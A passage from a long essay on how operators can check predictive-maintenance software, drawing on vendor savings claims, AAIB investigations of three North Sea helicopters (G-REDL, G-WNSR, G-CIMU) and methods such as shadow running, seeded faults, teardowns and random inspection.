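This claim is unusually well supported because engineers opened the generator and found a large crack. For most repairs, the operator is less sure that there was a serious fault. In the 1,000-pump fleet, replacing 59 bearings prevented nine failures and saved $605,000 after costs. A vendor who assumed that all 59 pumps would have failed would claim a saving of $5.6 million. The vendor would claim the same saving if only 3% of the alerts had been right, although the operator would then have lost about $118,000.

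The same question applies to published totals. GE estimated that its centre saved customers $70 million in 2014. If all of it came from the 132 prevented outages, each was worth about $530,000, and the total would fall by half if only half of those outages would have happened without the centre's intervention. The Army told GAO that predictive maintenance on Black Hawk helicopters had avoided $215 million in costs over six years and freed 5,324 maintenance hours. That is about $40,000 per hour, compared with about $3,800 for the Chinook, so labour can explain very little of the Black Hawk saving. The rest must come from parts and from failures that the Army assumed it had avoided. Engineers and managers should ask for these components separately, because an operator can check spending on parts against invoices.

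McKinsey's *Establishing the right analytics-based maintenance strategy* argues that the cost of unavoidable false positives offsets the savings from predictive maintenance in too many cases. McKinsey, a consultancy that advises companies on such programmes, recommends condition-based maintenance and advanced troubleshooting as more valuable alternatives.

### What staff and managers report

Surveys might show whether the people using these systems find them worthwhile, but vendors often produce these surveys. Business Wire's *Two-Thirds of DoD Aviation and Rail Organizations Experienced Preventable Fleet Downtime* (2023) describes a survey of decision-makers in US defence, commercial aviation and rail, in which 66% of maintenance, operations and IT teams reported downtime in the past year that predictive maintenance could have prevented. The research group MeriTalk ran the survey, and Shift5,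 which sells a platform for monitoring onboard systems, paid for it. Respondents could answer accurately only if they knew that software would have predicted the failure in time, and a buyer needs a field trial to find that out.

Claims about how many customers use predictive maintenance have a similar weakness. Batey (2026), in *Predictive Maintenance Uptake High Despite Privacy, Security Challenges*, reports that a panel made up of manufacturers told a business-aviation conference that the overwhelming majority of customers use their manufacturers' predictive maintenance. A customer who subscribes to a system but ignores most of its alerts could also count as using it.

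Farber and Agarwal report two usability studies by Idaho National Laboratory of a display tool called VIPER, one with nuclear plant staff and one with "new-generation engineers". Both groups received it favourably. The engineers found the diagnosis clear and the display fairly easy to use. Plant staff named trust as an important subject for research and asked to see the desired status of the equipment for comparison, which would make a diagnosis quicker to check. But like other satisfaction ratings, these answers can't establish whether the tool led to better decisions.

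Engineers' self-reported trust in the software may not match how they handle its alerts. Some who say they distrust it may still approve nearly every alert because checking takes too long, while others may reject the most important alerts despite saying they trust it. To detect such mismatches, an operator would have to compare each engineer's answers with their recorded decisions and with what technicians found in the machines.

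In Maintworld's *From Prediction to Decision*, Kai Goebel, who founded NASA's Prognostics Center of Excellence, recalls showing engineers a full probability distribution for a machine's time to failure. They wanted one number they could act on, ideally at the 99th percentile. Goebel takes this as a sign that users need training in uncertainty, and warns that people tend to trust machine-generated data too much.

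The engineers' request was reasonable if they meant the date that 99% of such machines would outlast, which is when the chance of failure reaches 1%. That date is right for a decision with an action threshold of 1%, but it would lead to maintenance too early for a pump with a threshold of 5%. It is also one of the hardest figures to support with data, because the conformal method needs at least 99 known failures to give a limit at that level. Software could let the engineer enter the costs of repair and failure, then show the date when the risk crosses the resulting threshold and the number of past failures used to estimate it.

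### Whether engineers lose the skill to check

Engineers who rely on a monitoring centre may get less practice at diagnosing faults themselves, but it is hard to attribute any loss of skill to the software. Entergy, for example, had cut plant staff to a minimum before it opened its centre, and those cuts also reduced the use of monitoring tools at the plants. It created the centre partly because experienced operators were becoming scarce. If plant staff were worse at diagnosis ten years later, the cause could be the centre, the earlier cuts or retirements.

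The centre may also have preserved some skills. It keeps experienced people working on faults from the whole fleet, so they see more cases than they would at one plant, and plant staff can spend a few days working beside them. But the specialists work from data, and someone who rarely stands beside a running pump has little chance to learn to hear a subtle change in vibration. Hearing such a change gives an engineer independent evidence when the sensors are wrong. Goebel expects engineers to oversee whole systems instead of single machines, and thinks software can't fully replace this ability.

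An operator could measure the change by testing engineers without the software, once before introducing it and then every year afterwards. The tests could use past cases with known teardown results, with different cases of similar difficulty each time. Some of the tests should use real machines, because an engineer who can still read a vibration plot may have forgotten what a failing bearing sounds like. Comparing the results with those from sites that adopt the software later would help to separate its effect from that of retirements and staff cuts.

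## What accident investigations found about failed checks

Operating records seldom show why a check failed, because a closed work order doesn't include what the engineer was thinking. Accident investigators can often find out, because they interview the engineers, recover the data that was on the screen and send the failed part to a laboratory. The UK's Air Accidents Investigation Branch (AAIB) has done this for three helicopters, registered G-REDL, G-WNSR and G-CIMU, that carried passengers to North Sea oil and gas platforms.

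All three had a health and usage monitoring system (HUMS), but none of the systems used modern machine learning. The software reduced vibration signals to indicators, then compared some with fixed limits or plotted them so that engineers could look for trends. The engineer's review was still much like a review in a plant with newer software. An engineer received a warning based on signals that people can't perceive, had an evening to decide whether the machine could run the next morning, and couldn't see the suspect part without opening a gearbox. If anything, a limit on one indicator is easier to question than the output of a trained model.

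### The particle in G-REDL's gearbox

On 1 April 2009, the Super Puma helicopter G-REDL was flying 14 passengers and two crew to Aberdeen when its main rotor gearbox broke apart. The rotor came off about 20 seconds later, and everyone on board died. Jarvis and Sleight (2011), in *Report on the accident to Aerospatiale (Eurocopter) AS332 L2 Super Puma*, traced the failure to a fatigue crack in a planet gear, one of eight small gears that circle a central gear in the gearbox's epicyclic module. The inside of each planet gear serves as the outer ring of a bearing, and the crack probably began there.

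The gearbox had chip detectors, magnetic plugs that collect metal debris from the oil. If a particle is long enough to bridge two contacts on the plug, HUMS records a warning. On 24 March, it recorded 667 warnings from the epicyclic module's detector, probably because one particle kept making and breaking the contact. Nobody saw them, apparently because the memory card didn't close down properly. The card may have been full, since the rotors had run for more than ten hours that day. When a card didn't close down properly, the ground software loaded the data but displayed no alerts. The operator had seen this problem before but didn't know its full consequences.

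Jarvis and Sleight reconstructed what the engineers did the next day.

1. After the morning's first trip, the software reported a chip warning. The helicopter had already left again. The pilots who had just flown it had noticed nothing unusual, so the operator let it finish the second trip and then took it out of service for the day.
2. When it returned, engineers inspected the gearbox's chip detectors and found no particles. One detector was loose, so they replaced it.
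3. The data from the second trip contained 94 more warnings, and the software referred the engineers to a work card for faults in the detection system. One of them removed the epicyclic detector again and found a particle measuring 2.88 by 0.8 mm.
4. The engineer didn't think this was unusual. Technicians had replaced the rotor head on 1 March, and the same job had left particles in other helicopters. Even so, the operator planned to replace the gearbox.
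5. The engineers had also seen an odd vibration trend in another gear. They phoned the manufacturer about it and mentioned the particle. The manufacturer's specialist understood that a few particles had turned up at the bottom of the main gearbox, and passed this on to a mechanical expert.
6. At 5:23 p.m. the manufacturer sent an email telling the engineers to follow a work card for identifying particles. If the debris covered less than 50 mm², they should also check a nut on the rotor brake. If they found nothing abnormal, the helicopter could fly in the morning.
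7. The engineers drained and filtered the gearbox oil and found no more particles. From the descriptions on the card and the particle's appearance, they decided it was silver or cadmium plating, which the card called "unimportant". They cancelled the gearbox replacement.

Most of these steps were reasonable given what each person believed. But the maintenance manual required engineers who found a particle on this detector to open the epicyclic module and collect any debris from the magnets inside. The engineers didn't consult the manual, and the manufacturer believed they had already done this work. The particle covered about 2.3 mm², less than 5% of the manufacturer's size limit, so the limit could only reassure the engineers.

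Two facts counted against the engineers' explanations. The helicopter had flown more than 100 hours between the rotor-head replacement and the discovery of the particle, and HUMS had recorded no chip warnings until the day before. Debris from the replacement would probably have appeared sooner. Also, neither silver nor cadmium is magnetic, so a flake of plating shouldn't stick to a magnet unless some steel had come away with it. The card described simple chemical tests, but the engineers identified the particle by eye and had no photographs for comparison.

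Even if the particle was probably harmless, the operator shouldn't have cancelled the gearbox replacement. Suppose that one in 200 particles found after a rotor-head replacement comes from a failing gear, a 0.5% chance. If replacing the gearbox cost $200,000 and a crash cost $200 million, the action threshold would be 0.1%, so the operator should still have replaced it. To justify cancelling, the engineers would have needed to be 99.9% sure that the particle was harmless.

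### Why later checks found nothing

After finding the particle, the engineers inspected the chip detectors and downloaded the HUMS data whenever the helicopter returned to Aberdeen, and they found nothing more. The helicopter crashed 36 flying hours after they had found the particle.

A clean check is reassuring only if a failing gear would probably have produced a finding, and in this gearbox it might well have produced none. The magnets inside were meant to catch most of the epicyclic module's debris before it reached the main gearbox, and only some of the oil flowed past the module's own detector. HUMS calculated 98 indicators for the module, but only 18 had alert limits, and none of those were for bearings. Some of the bearing indicators were invalid because the software used the wrong gear ratios.

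Valid indicators might not have helped either. The manufacturer reviewed the HUMS data for every case of similar bearing damage found on this type of helicopter between the accident and August 2010, and found no change in vibration in any of them. A clean vibration record should therefore have barely changed the engineers' estimate.

A later case suggests that identifying the particle correctly might not have been enough. In March 2011, engineers found several small particles in another Super Puma, G-REDN, and the manufacturer confirmed that one was steel. The operator monitored the gearbox closely for 25 flying hours, found no more particles and ended the close monitoring. Three more particles appeared 87 flying hours after the original discovery, and the workshop then found five damaged areas on a planet gear.

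In 2009, the card also allowed a gearbox with a small amount of steel debris to return to service with 25 hours of close monitoring. G-REDL's engineers had ordered roughly that much monitoring anyway. Their more serious mistakes were probably leaving the module closed and cancelling the replacement. Nobody can be sure what they would have found in the module, because the accident destroyed most of the plate that held the magnets. However, the AAIB's summary of the investigation, *Report on the accident to Aerospatiale (Eurocopter) AS332 L2 Super Puma, G-REDL* (2011), notes two dents in the particle that suggest the module contained other debris.

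### The warning on G-WNSR's chart

In the second case, HUMS clearly detected the failing part. The AAIB's *Report on the accident to Sikorsky S-92A, G-WNSR* (2018) describes how a bearing in the tail rotor controls failed on 28 December 2016. As the helicopter was landing on a gas platform, it spun 187° and stopped near the edge of the deck. None of the 11 people on board were hurt, but if the pilots had lost control earlier in the flight, the helicopter would probably have fallen into the sea.

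One HUMS indicator was the ratio of the tail gearbox's vibration energy between 15 and 20 kHz to that helicopter's normal level. A healthy reading was about 1, and the alert limit was 1.75. The day before the accident, the indicator reached just over 17.

The main HUMS program showed no problems that evening because this indicator was in a separate tool, which plotted the readings but didn't issue alerts. The tool's chart covered 82 days. The two highest readings came from the last hour, so they took up about 0.05% of the chart's width and were almost invisible at the right-hand edge.

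The engineer on duty noticed that the chart looked wrong. Its vertical scale had stretched to fit the high readings, so the red limit line was near the bottom instead of the top. The engineer and a colleague suspected a reading above the limit and tried to zoom in. In the main program, dragging the mouse to the right and either up or down zoomed in, but in the separate tool, dragging up zoomed out. After several failed attempts, they thought the strange scale might be a software glitch.

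The engineer was still uneasy and intended to tell the supervisor but forgot. Earlier in the shift, the engineer had gone home to meet the police about an attempted break-in. The AAIB thinks this and the engineer's concentration on other safety checks probably caused the lapse. The engineer released the helicopter shortly before midnight.

The engineers could have estimated the highest reading without the zoom function. The limit line was about a tenth of the way up the chart, so the highest reading had to be about ten times the limit. They could also have opened another helicopter's chart to see whether it had the same supposed glitch, or called the operator's HUMS support team, which was always available. A rule against releasing a helicopter with an unexplained reading would have protected them from both the confusing display and the forgotten reminder.

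Engineers may have had other reasons to be sceptical of this indicator. In 2015, the manufacturer had raised the limit to 2.5 for users of its newer software because of many false alerts. After the accident, operators around the world removed 19 of these bearing assemblies for examination, ten of them because the indicator was above 1.75. Eighteen had no unusual wear, including at least nine of the ten removed because of the indicator. But a reading of 17 is much stronger evidence than one just above 1.75, and the AAIB concluded that the operator would have replaced the bearing if the engineers had identified the high readings.

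### Four flying hours from warning to failure

Only about four flying hours passed between the first reading above the limit and the failure. The operator allowed at most five flying hours between downloads, compared with 25 in UK guidance. If downloads are exactly five hours apart and a four-hour warning is equally likely to begin at any point between them, someone has a chance to see the warning in time in 80% of cases. With downloads 25 hours apart, the figure is 16%.

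G-WNSR's engineers had that chance because the bearing began to show signs of failure shortly before an overnight stop. A support team in Norway also reviewed the data, but not until the next morning. The team spotted the high readings and phoned Aberdeen at 1:11 p.m., more than four hours after the accident.

By then there had been other signs. On the morning flight to the first platform, nine of the 12 readings were above the limit, but the data stayed on the memory card. (The AAIB recommended that crews be able to see such warnings before take-off and after landing.) When the helicopter lifted off from that platform, it swung 45° to the right, even though the pilot was pressing the left pedal all the way down. The pilots landed, tried again, found that the controls responded normally and blamed the wind.

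The manufacturer later found that pilots very rarely used full pedal in flight, but had done so in every earlier failure of this bearing. The pilots therefore had independent evidence of the fault, but they didn't know what it meant and couldn't see the HUMS readings that would have supported it.

### The bearing that G-CIMU's sensors didn't cover

On 13 June 2022, maintenance staff in Norwich found a hole in a cover on the tail of G-CIMU, a Leonardo AW139 that had made seven platform landings that day. The bearing under the cover, which connected the pilot's pedal controls to the spinning tail rotor, was badly damaged. The AAIB (2026) concluded that the pilots would probably have lost control of the tail rotor if the helicopter had kept flying. In 2018, a similar bearing seized in another Leonardo model, an AW169, which crashed in Leicester, killing all five people on board.

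The operator had reviewed G-CIMU's HUMS data as usual and seen nothing relevant. The engineers' review may have been sound, because the system could monitor the vibration of 60 components but not this bearing. When the manufacturer analysed the data again after the discovery, it found no worrying trend and concluded that the existing sensor couldn't have detected the failure. An engineer who took the clean data as evidence that the whole tail was healthy would have needed the list of monitored parts to see the mistake.

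There was evidence of the problem outside the vibration data. On one of that day's flights, a pilot remarked in passing that the pedals seemed strange, with one further forward than the other. HUMS also recorded pedal positions, but its usual analysis didn't look for trends in them.

AAIB investigators examined these pedal positions for nearly 900 flights since January. They averaged the position over selected periods of more than 100 seconds at 145 to 150 knots. At a steady speed, the tail rotor must produce about the same thrust, so the pedals should stay in about the same place. A worn bearing changes how far the blades turn for a given pedal movement. The average was stable until about 7 June, then shifted progressively over the last 15 flying hours before staff found the damage.

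An engineer can understand this signal without any knowledge of vibration analysis, and it doesn't depend on the vibration sensors. Nobody knows how many false alerts it would produce. The investigators looked at four other helicopters without bearing problems and found that each had a fairly stable average, though at a different level. With such a small sample, the share of healthy helicopters giving a false alert could be as high as about 50%, at 95% confidence. The AAIB recommended that the manufacturer explore the method.

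### The manufacturer's explanation

The operator's records seemed to explain the failure. In 2020, its technicians had removed and refitted the bearing, which the maintenance manual prohibited. Technicians remove the bearing by pressing on its inner ring, so the force passes through the balls to the outer ring. The manufacturer and the European regulator, EASA, thought this had probably dented the tracks the balls run on, and that the damage grew after the bearing returned to service. In the weeks after the discovery, they required operators to withdraw refitted bearings and reduced the permitted life of the others.

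Other evidence fitted this explanation poorly. Before the prohibition, technicians had removed and refitted these bearings in the same way for more than seven years without many failures. The manufacturer had introduced the prohibition as a precaution after a bearing failed in flight in 2012 for reasons nobody had established. The investigators also found no damage in the seven other bearings that G-CIMU's operator had refitted.

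The AAIB therefore asked for a test under the worst conditions. The manufacturer made a bearing and housing with the tightest fit the design allowed, used very little grease and tilted the removal tool to concentrate the force on one side. The bearing came out at 18,894 newtons, about 50% above its specified static limit, and then accidentally hit the end of the test rig. A CT scan and an inspection of the dismantled bearing found no damage.

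The AAIB concluded that removal couldn't have caused the failures in 2012 or 2022. One test is weak evidence for such a firm conclusion, especially as the manufacturer dismantled the bearing instead of running it to see whether it would wear faster. But the test conditions were deliberately harsh, and the result agrees with the condition of the seven refitted bearings. The cause is still unknown because G-CIMU's bearing was too badly damaged to show how the failure began.

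The mistaken theory determined which bearings engineers inspected. The first measures focused on refitted bearings and those with long service. A later bulletin called for operators to inspect other bearings more often, but only after 1,200 flying hours. The bearing in the Leicester accident had failed after 330 hours. The investigators couldn't establish whether the two models shared a failure mechanism, but they found no evidence that ruled it out.

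Italy's accident investigators, whose advisers included the manufacturer and EASA, disagreed with parts of the AAIB's report. They wrote that the main lesson should be to follow maintenance rules, and that AW139s had flown nearly 4.7 million hours without an accident that might be related to this bearing. By the rule of three, that record shows only that such accidents probably happen less than once in 1.6 million hours. A breach of the rule against refitting doesn't explain why this bearing failed when the seven others didn't, though operators should still follow the rule.

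### How the failures differ

| Case | Available evidence | Why the check failed | A step that might have worked |
|---|---|---|---|
| G-REDL | A metal particle, 36 flying hours before the accident | Engineers misread the evidence | Opening the module or replacing the gearbox |
| G-WNSR | Readings up to ten times the limit, starting four flying hours before the accident | The display hid the readings, and the engineer forgot to report the odd chart | Keeping the helicopter in the hangar until someone explained the chart |
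| G-CIMU, before discovery | A shift in pedal position, starting 15 flying hours before discovery | The evidence was outside the system's routine analysis | Following up the pilot's remark or tracking pedal position |
| G-CIMU, after discovery | Seven refitted bearings without damage | Experts accepted a plausible theory before testing it | Testing the theory before relying on it |

Better analysis of the same vibration data would probably not have prevented the G-REDL accident. After the crash, the manufacturer's specialists calculated extra indicators from the raw data and found two rising trends, but they said these trends would not have led them to recommend any maintenance. For G-WNSR, the existing indicator was accurate enough, but the engineers needed a clearer display. G-CIMU needed another sensor or a different use of its pedal data. An operator that measured only the accuracy of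 its alerts would have missed all these weaknesses.

In both accidents, people noticed something odd and accepted a harmless explanation, such as recent maintenance, a software glitch or the wind. Such explanations are usually correct, so people learn to accept them. Engineers can guard against this by asking what else should be true if the explanation is right. For example, debris from a rotor-head replacement should appear soon after the work. But these tests can give the expected result even when the explanation is wrong. G-WNSR's pilots tested the controls before leaving the first platform, and the helicopter responded normally because the fault was intermittent.

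Second opinions also failed in all three cases. The manufacturer's experts based their advice to G-REDL's engineers on a mistaken account of where the particle was. G-WNSR's second engineer looked at the same chart as the first and had the same trouble with the zoom function, and the AAIB thinks the two engineers reinforced each other's belief in a glitch. In G-CIMU's case, the manufacturer and the regulator agreed on a theory that neither had tested. Only the Norwegian team, which examined G-WNSR's data separately, identified the problem, but it did so too late. After that accident, the operator required a check by a second licensed engineer before releasing a helicopter. This will help most if the second engineer examines the data before hearing the first engineer's conclusion.

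### Missing successes and hindsight

Accident reports can't show how often checks succeed, because a successful check rarely leads to an investigation. Jarvis and Sleight mention some probable successes. The manufacturer recorded nine cases of surface damage to planet gears in this type of helicopter between 2001 and 2009. In 2010 alone, G-REDL's operator removed gearboxes for repair on seven occasions after finding particles.

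These numbers don't give a detection rate. The manufacturer's list was incomplete, and anecdotal evidence suggested that workshops had thrown away rejected gears without sending them for investigation. Nobody knows how many of the removed gearboxes would have failed. Systematic inspection of removed parts would help with both problems. The reports also can't show how often engineers correctly blamed a particle on recent maintenance.

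Hindsight creates another difficulty, because investigators who know which part failed can search the old data for anything unusual around it. In G-REDL's data, they found two bearing indicators that had been rising since October 2008. The trends were false because the software was using a sensor on a different gearbox. The cockpit recording also contained a strong 1,022 Hz tone that was absent from recordings of other Super Pumas, and its source remains unknown. Such searches will often find coincidences. If each of the epicyclic module's 98 indicators had a 2% chance of rising over a few weeks in a healthy gearbox, about two would be rising at any time.

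Hindsight can also make a new warning method look better than it is. After the G-WNSR accident, the manufacturer developed algorithms that would have given just over 16 flying hours' warning instead of four. But it developed them knowing that this bearing had failed, so they may give less warning of the next failure. A fairer test would use data from other helicopters, including healthy ones.

The engineers' decisions need the same kind of test. Other engineers could review the evidence that G-REDL's team had on the afternoon of 25 March 2009, mixed with similar cases that ended harmlessly. If most of them also cancelled the gearbox replacement, the operator would have more reason to change its procedures than to blame the people on that shift.

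## Tests that create the missing evidence

The rig test on the AW139 bearing undermined an explanation that both the manufacturer and the regulator had accepted. Operators can also arrange tests of their prediction software, and many cost much less than a failure.

### Recording predictions without acting on them

Shadow running means operating the software and recording its predictions without letting them affect maintenance. Before the trial, the operator fixes the software version, the alert limit, the period each prediction covers and what will count as a failure. The software writes every prediction to a file that neither the vendor nor the maintenance team can change. Maintenance staff work as usual without seeing the predictions, and an analyst scores the predictions at the end.

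The trial measures calibration, precision and the warning time that staff would have had. It also stops a vendor from choosing the alert limit after seeing which machines failed. Its main drawbacks are the analyst time it takes and any failures that staff could have prevented by acting on the predictions. A named engineer outside the maintenance team should therefore see any prediction above a preset danger limit and be free to intervene. The analyst records any intervention and does not count it for or against the software.

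Shadow running doesn't remove censoring, because staff still make their usual repairs. A year at one plant will also include few serious failures. Testing on old data is quicker but easier to bias. Saxena and colleagues, for example, chose their test period because of a known pump failure. In a shadow run, nobody knows beforehand which machines will fail.

The pedal-position trend that investigators found on G-CIMU would suit such a trial. The manufacturer could set a limit for the shift in position, calculate the average after every AW139 flight for a year, and count the helicopters that exceed it. If no bearings failed, the trial would measure the false-alert rate but would not show how many failures the method detects.

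### Putting known faults into machines

A seeded fault is a defect that someone introduces deliberately to see whether monitoring detects it. For a pump bearing, technicians might cut notches of several sizes into the rings of some bearings, mix these with undamaged ones, and run them all on a rig at different speeds and loads. The people reading the software's output shouldn't know which bearings have notches. The test measures the share of faults detected at each size and the share of undamaged bearings that cause false alerts. It can also cover faults that the plant has never had. Small bearings are cheap enough to damage by the dozen, but few operators could afford the 29 helicopter gearboxes they would need to show a 90% detection rate.

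A clean notch may be easier to detect than natural damage, because its sharp edges produce a regular knock. A natural pit has a rough outline and often comes with contaminated grease or a worn cage. It may also produce heat and debris that a notch doesn't. To find out how much these differences matter, engineers can run naturally damaged bearings on the same rig and compare the signals. They can also wear out a bearing on the rig and compare its damage with that on bearings from service. The AAIB's *Leonardo AW139, G-CIMU* (2026) describes a rig test from the investigation of the Leicester accident that simulated the suspected failure and left a bearing with damage similar to that on bearings removed from other helicopters. This supports using the rig to study that failure, although the evidence comes from only one rig-tested bearing.

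Operators can also seed faults in the rest of the system to see whether engineers notice them, for example by loosening an accelerometer, swapping two cables or adding an old fault recording to a training copy of the software. A high reading planted in a training copy of G-WNSR's charting tool could have revealed the problem with its zoom function before a real bearing failed. Each test case needs a hidden label so that nobody orders a repair for it or later counts it as a real fault.

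### Opening removed parts

A teardown inspection compares a part's predicted condition with its actual condition. The analyst writes down the fault the software predicts, including its location and severity. Workshop staff then dismantle the part without seeing the prediction and record the damage on a fixed scale, with photographs and measurements.

If the workshop opens only parts removed because of alerts, the operator learns how often alerts are correct but not which faults they missed. Opening parts removed on schedule can reveal some of those missed faults, and the operator has already paid for the removal. These teardowns take extra workshop time and can sacrifice parts that could have gone back into service. Scheduled removals also all happen at about the same age, so they reveal little about early failures. A teardown can't show how long a damaged part would have lasted.

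The teardowns that followed the G-WNSR accident showed that readings just above the alert limit were poor evidence of wear. After the Leicester accident, investigators took apart the accident bearing, three damaged bearings from other helicopters and the one from the rig, and the AAIB used them to reconstruct nine stages of damage. At first, the balls left a band of marks on the inner ring and pushed grease out of the contact area. The steel under the running surface then changed, the grease and the cage broke down, and finally the bearing seized and turned the control shaft. Developers can use such a sequence to find the stage at which a sensor first responds. The accident bearing had the worst damage and the fewest flying hours of those examined, so flying hours were a poor guide to damage.

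Waiting for a part to fail can destroy this evidence. When the AW169's bearing seized, the control shaft could turn freely, so the bearing suffered no further damage. The AW139 has a nut with the opposite thread, which tightens when the bearing seizes. The tail rotor then keeps grinding the bearing until nothing remains to show how the damage started. This is why investigators could not establish the original cause of either the 2012 or the 2022 AW139 failure.

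### The dispute over inspecting helicopter parts

Since 2015, EASA has asked helicopter manufacturers seeking certification to set up a Continued Integrity Verification Programme (CIVP), but only in guidance. The manufacturer lists its assumptions about each critical part, such as how fast it wears or whether it corrodes, then checks them through teardowns and similar inspections of parts from helicopters in service.

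The current edition, EASA's *Post Certification Actions to Verify the Continued Integrity of Rotorcraft Critical Parts* (2026), gives an example in which engineers check a gearbox pinion for corrosion on ten helicopters at 1,000 flying hours, ten at 2,500 and ten at 5,000. For planet-gear bearings, the example tests the monitoring system by checking whether the chip detector gives a warning before the damage is advanced. This would have been worth checking on G-REDL's gearbox. EASA says the numbers are only illustrative, and ten helicopters are too few for much confidence. Even if all ten were sound, up to 26% of the fleet could still have the problem, at 95% confidence, assuming the helicopters were chosen at random.

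The push for a binding rule came from a fatal accident in Norway in 2016, when the gearbox of a Super Puma registered LN-OJF failed. According to EASA's *Explanatory Note to Decision 2023/001/R* (2023), Norwegian investigators asked EASA in 2018 to make sure that design assumptions for critical parts stay valid for as long as the parts are in service. In February 2022, EASA proposed making the CIVP a certification requirement.

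EASA's *Comment-Response Document (CRD) 2022-01* (2023) records the objections. The US regulator, the FAA, argued that the critical-parts rule was meant for quality control and was the wrong place to require tracking of parts in the field. It suggested withdrawing the proposal until regulators had coordinated internationally. The European Helicopter Association wanted proof that the safety benefit justified the extra work for operators. The manufacturer Bell and a manufacturers' association, GAMA, said that nobody had assessed the cost, and that a routine update of the rules should contain only simple, uncontroversial changes. GAMA added that the draft went beyond critical parts and left responsibilities unclear. Canada's regulator instead wanted the wording strengthened from "should" to "must".

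EASA replied that the programme was critical to keeping these parts sound throughout their service life. But after a webinar with industry and national authorities in November 2022, it left the CIVP out of the amendments it adopted in February 2023 and promised separate rulemaking. The complaint about cost was reasonable, since EASA had done only a light impact assessment for the whole package. That was a reason to estimate the cost, but it doesn't show that the inspections would be poor value.

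In August 2023, at the end of the Leicester investigation, the AAIB made two recommendations to EASA. The first was to require post-removal inspection programmes through the certification rules, and the second was to require them for critical parts already in service. The AAIB's *G-VSKP Safety Recommendation Document* (2024) shows that EASA kept the first under review and rejected the second. EASA argued that manufacturers must already collect and investigate reports of problems with critical parts, including those about parts that operators reject early. The AAIB rated this answer "not adequate" because helicopter types already flying would get no programme. EASA repeated its refusal in July 2025 in its *Response from European Union Aviation Safety Authority* (2025) to the Leicester coroner.

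The existing duty works only if somebody notices a problem, reports it and keeps the part. AW139 operators used to throw away bearings that felt rough in routine checks. After the 2012 failure, the bearing's manufacturer examined seven other bearings, with between 98 and 7,000 flying hours, and found no abnormal wear. But even if those seven were a random sample, about a third of the fleet's bearings could still have been wearing abnormally.

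In May 2026, the AAIB issued Recommendation 2026-003, asking the manufacturer, Leonardo, to examine AW139 tail rotor bearings that operators have rejected early, along with a sample of serviceable ones removed at a range of flying hours. The Italian investigators replied that the effort might be out of proportion to the benefit. They added that a 2022 bulletin already required operators to return suspect bearings, and that the few returned had shown no deterioration. But the AAIB writes that operators dispose of rejected bearings because nothing requires the bearings to be investigated further. EASA never made the bulletin mandatory, which may explain the disagreement.

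The Italian reply in fact supports the case for sampling. If operators return few bearings despite a request, the manufacturer can't tell whether those few are typical. If they return only suspect bearings, it can't find damage that the routine check misses. In the AAIB's own teardowns, a bearing that failed an inspection in June 2022 had fatigue damage on its running surfaces, probably from debris, while one that an operator rejected in January 2024 for leaking grease had no such damage.

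EASA has meanwhile resumed work on a rule. Its *Rulemaking Group Composition* (2025) lists Leonardo, Airbus Helicopters, Bell and Sikorsky, along with the Swiss, Italian and UK authorities and the helicopter associations. In April 2026, EASA limited its guidance to critical parts until the group finishes. The guidance creates no new requirement, so a manufacturer of an older type can still choose not to inspect.

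### Inspecting machines without alerts

Random inspection is the most direct way to estimate how many faults the software misses. The operator lists every machine without an alert, selects some with a random number generator and inspects them the same way as machines with alerts. Replacing a selected machine that is hard to reach with an easier one could bias the estimate, because machines that are hard to reach may also get the least maintenance. Technicians should receive one mixed list that doesn't show which machines had alerts, because they may look less carefully at those they expect to be sound.

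Most of these inspections will find nothing, so they can be hard to justify to a manager. Opening a healthy machine can also damage it, so the operator should inspect during planned stops or use methods that don't require dismantling. Random inspection can't reveal faults that the inspection method misses, or faults that start and lead to failure between inspections.

After the Leicester accident, EASA ordered a one-off inspection of the tail rotor bearing on every AW169 and AW189, not just a random sample. These helicopters had no sensor for the bearing's vibration at the time, so a healthy HUMS record gave little reassurance. Operators rejected a number of bearings and sent some to the AAIB. Inspecting the whole fleet was justified because a failure of this bearing had just killed five people, but for ordinary pumps a sample is usually enough.

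A sample can also concentrate on doubtful cases. Pumps with a probability just below the alert limit might have a one in two chance of selection, and the rest a one in ten chance. The analyst then counts each fault found in the first group twice and each fault in the second group ten times.

### Adding a second measurement

A second measurement provides independent evidence if it responds to a different physical effect and the software doesn't already use it. Oil analysis detects metal worn from gears and bearings. Thermography uses an infrared camera to find heat from friction or a poor electrical connection. A borescope, a small camera on a thin tube, lets technicians see internal surfaces without dismantling the machine. These methods usually cost much less than a teardown, but each can miss faults. A filter may catch the metal before anyone takes an oil sample, a lightly loaded machine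 may stay cool, and a borescope can't show a crack beneath the surface.

After the Leicester accident, rig tests showed that the tail rotor bearing grew consistently hotter as it deteriorated, so the manufacturer added a heat-sensitive strip that technicians could read. EASA made the strip mandatory in February 2019. The manufacturer later moved an accelerometer to where it could pick up the bearing's vibration. Operators could choose whether to fit it, but those that did had to report the data and continue the mandatory inspections. Engineers could therefore compare the readings with what the inspections found, much as in a shadow run. The manufacturer said that neither device would fit the AW139's actuator, and the AAIB has asked it to find another way to monitor the actuator bearing's vibration.

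Two independent methods also give an estimate of the faults that both have missed. Suppose vibration monitoring finds 20 confirmed faults, oil analysis finds 15, and 12 of these are the same. Vibration monitoring found 12 of the 15 faults that oil analysis found, or 80%. If it finds 80% of all faults, there must be 25 in total. In general,

estimated total = (found by method A × found by method B) / found by both.

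Together the methods found 23 different faults, so about two remain undetected. Ecologists use the same calculation to estimate animal populations from two rounds of trapping. The calculation assumes that faults found by one method are no easier than average for the other to find. Severe faults are usually easier for both to find, so the number missed is probably higher than two.

### A one-year plan for 200 pumps

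Suppose an operator wants to test software on 200 similar pumps whose failures are expensive but not dangerous. Assume for now that a $500 inspection reliably shows whether a pump has a fault.

1. Every 60 days, the analyst saves a prediction for each pump, whether or not it has an alert. The record includes the probability of failure within 60 days, the suspected fault and the software version. A year gives about 1,200 predictions for periods that don't overlap.
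2. Technicians inspect every pump that gets an alert before anyone repairs it. Suppose 40 pumps get alerts during the year and 16 of them have a fault.
3. Staff record every failure, and every fault that routine maintenance finds, on pumps without alerts. These are known misses. Suppose there are none.
4. At the end of the year, the analyst lists the 160 pumps that never had an alert and draws 60 at random for inspection.

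Precision is 16 in 40, or 40%, with a 95% range of about 25% to 57%. To find the limit on missed faults, suppose that M of the 160 pumps have one. The chance that a random sample of 60 includes none of them is

(100/160) × (99/159) × (98/158) × …, with M factors.

The chance that the inspections miss every faulty pump is 5.6% if there are six and 3.4% if there are seven. If the inspections find nothing, the operator can be 95% confident that no more than six of the 160 pumps have a fault. The software would then have detected at least 16 out of 22 faulty pumps.

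| Faulty pumps found among the 60 | 95% upper limit among all 160 | Lowest detection rate at that limit |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 6 | 73% |
| 1 | 10 | 62% |
| 2 | 14 | 53% |

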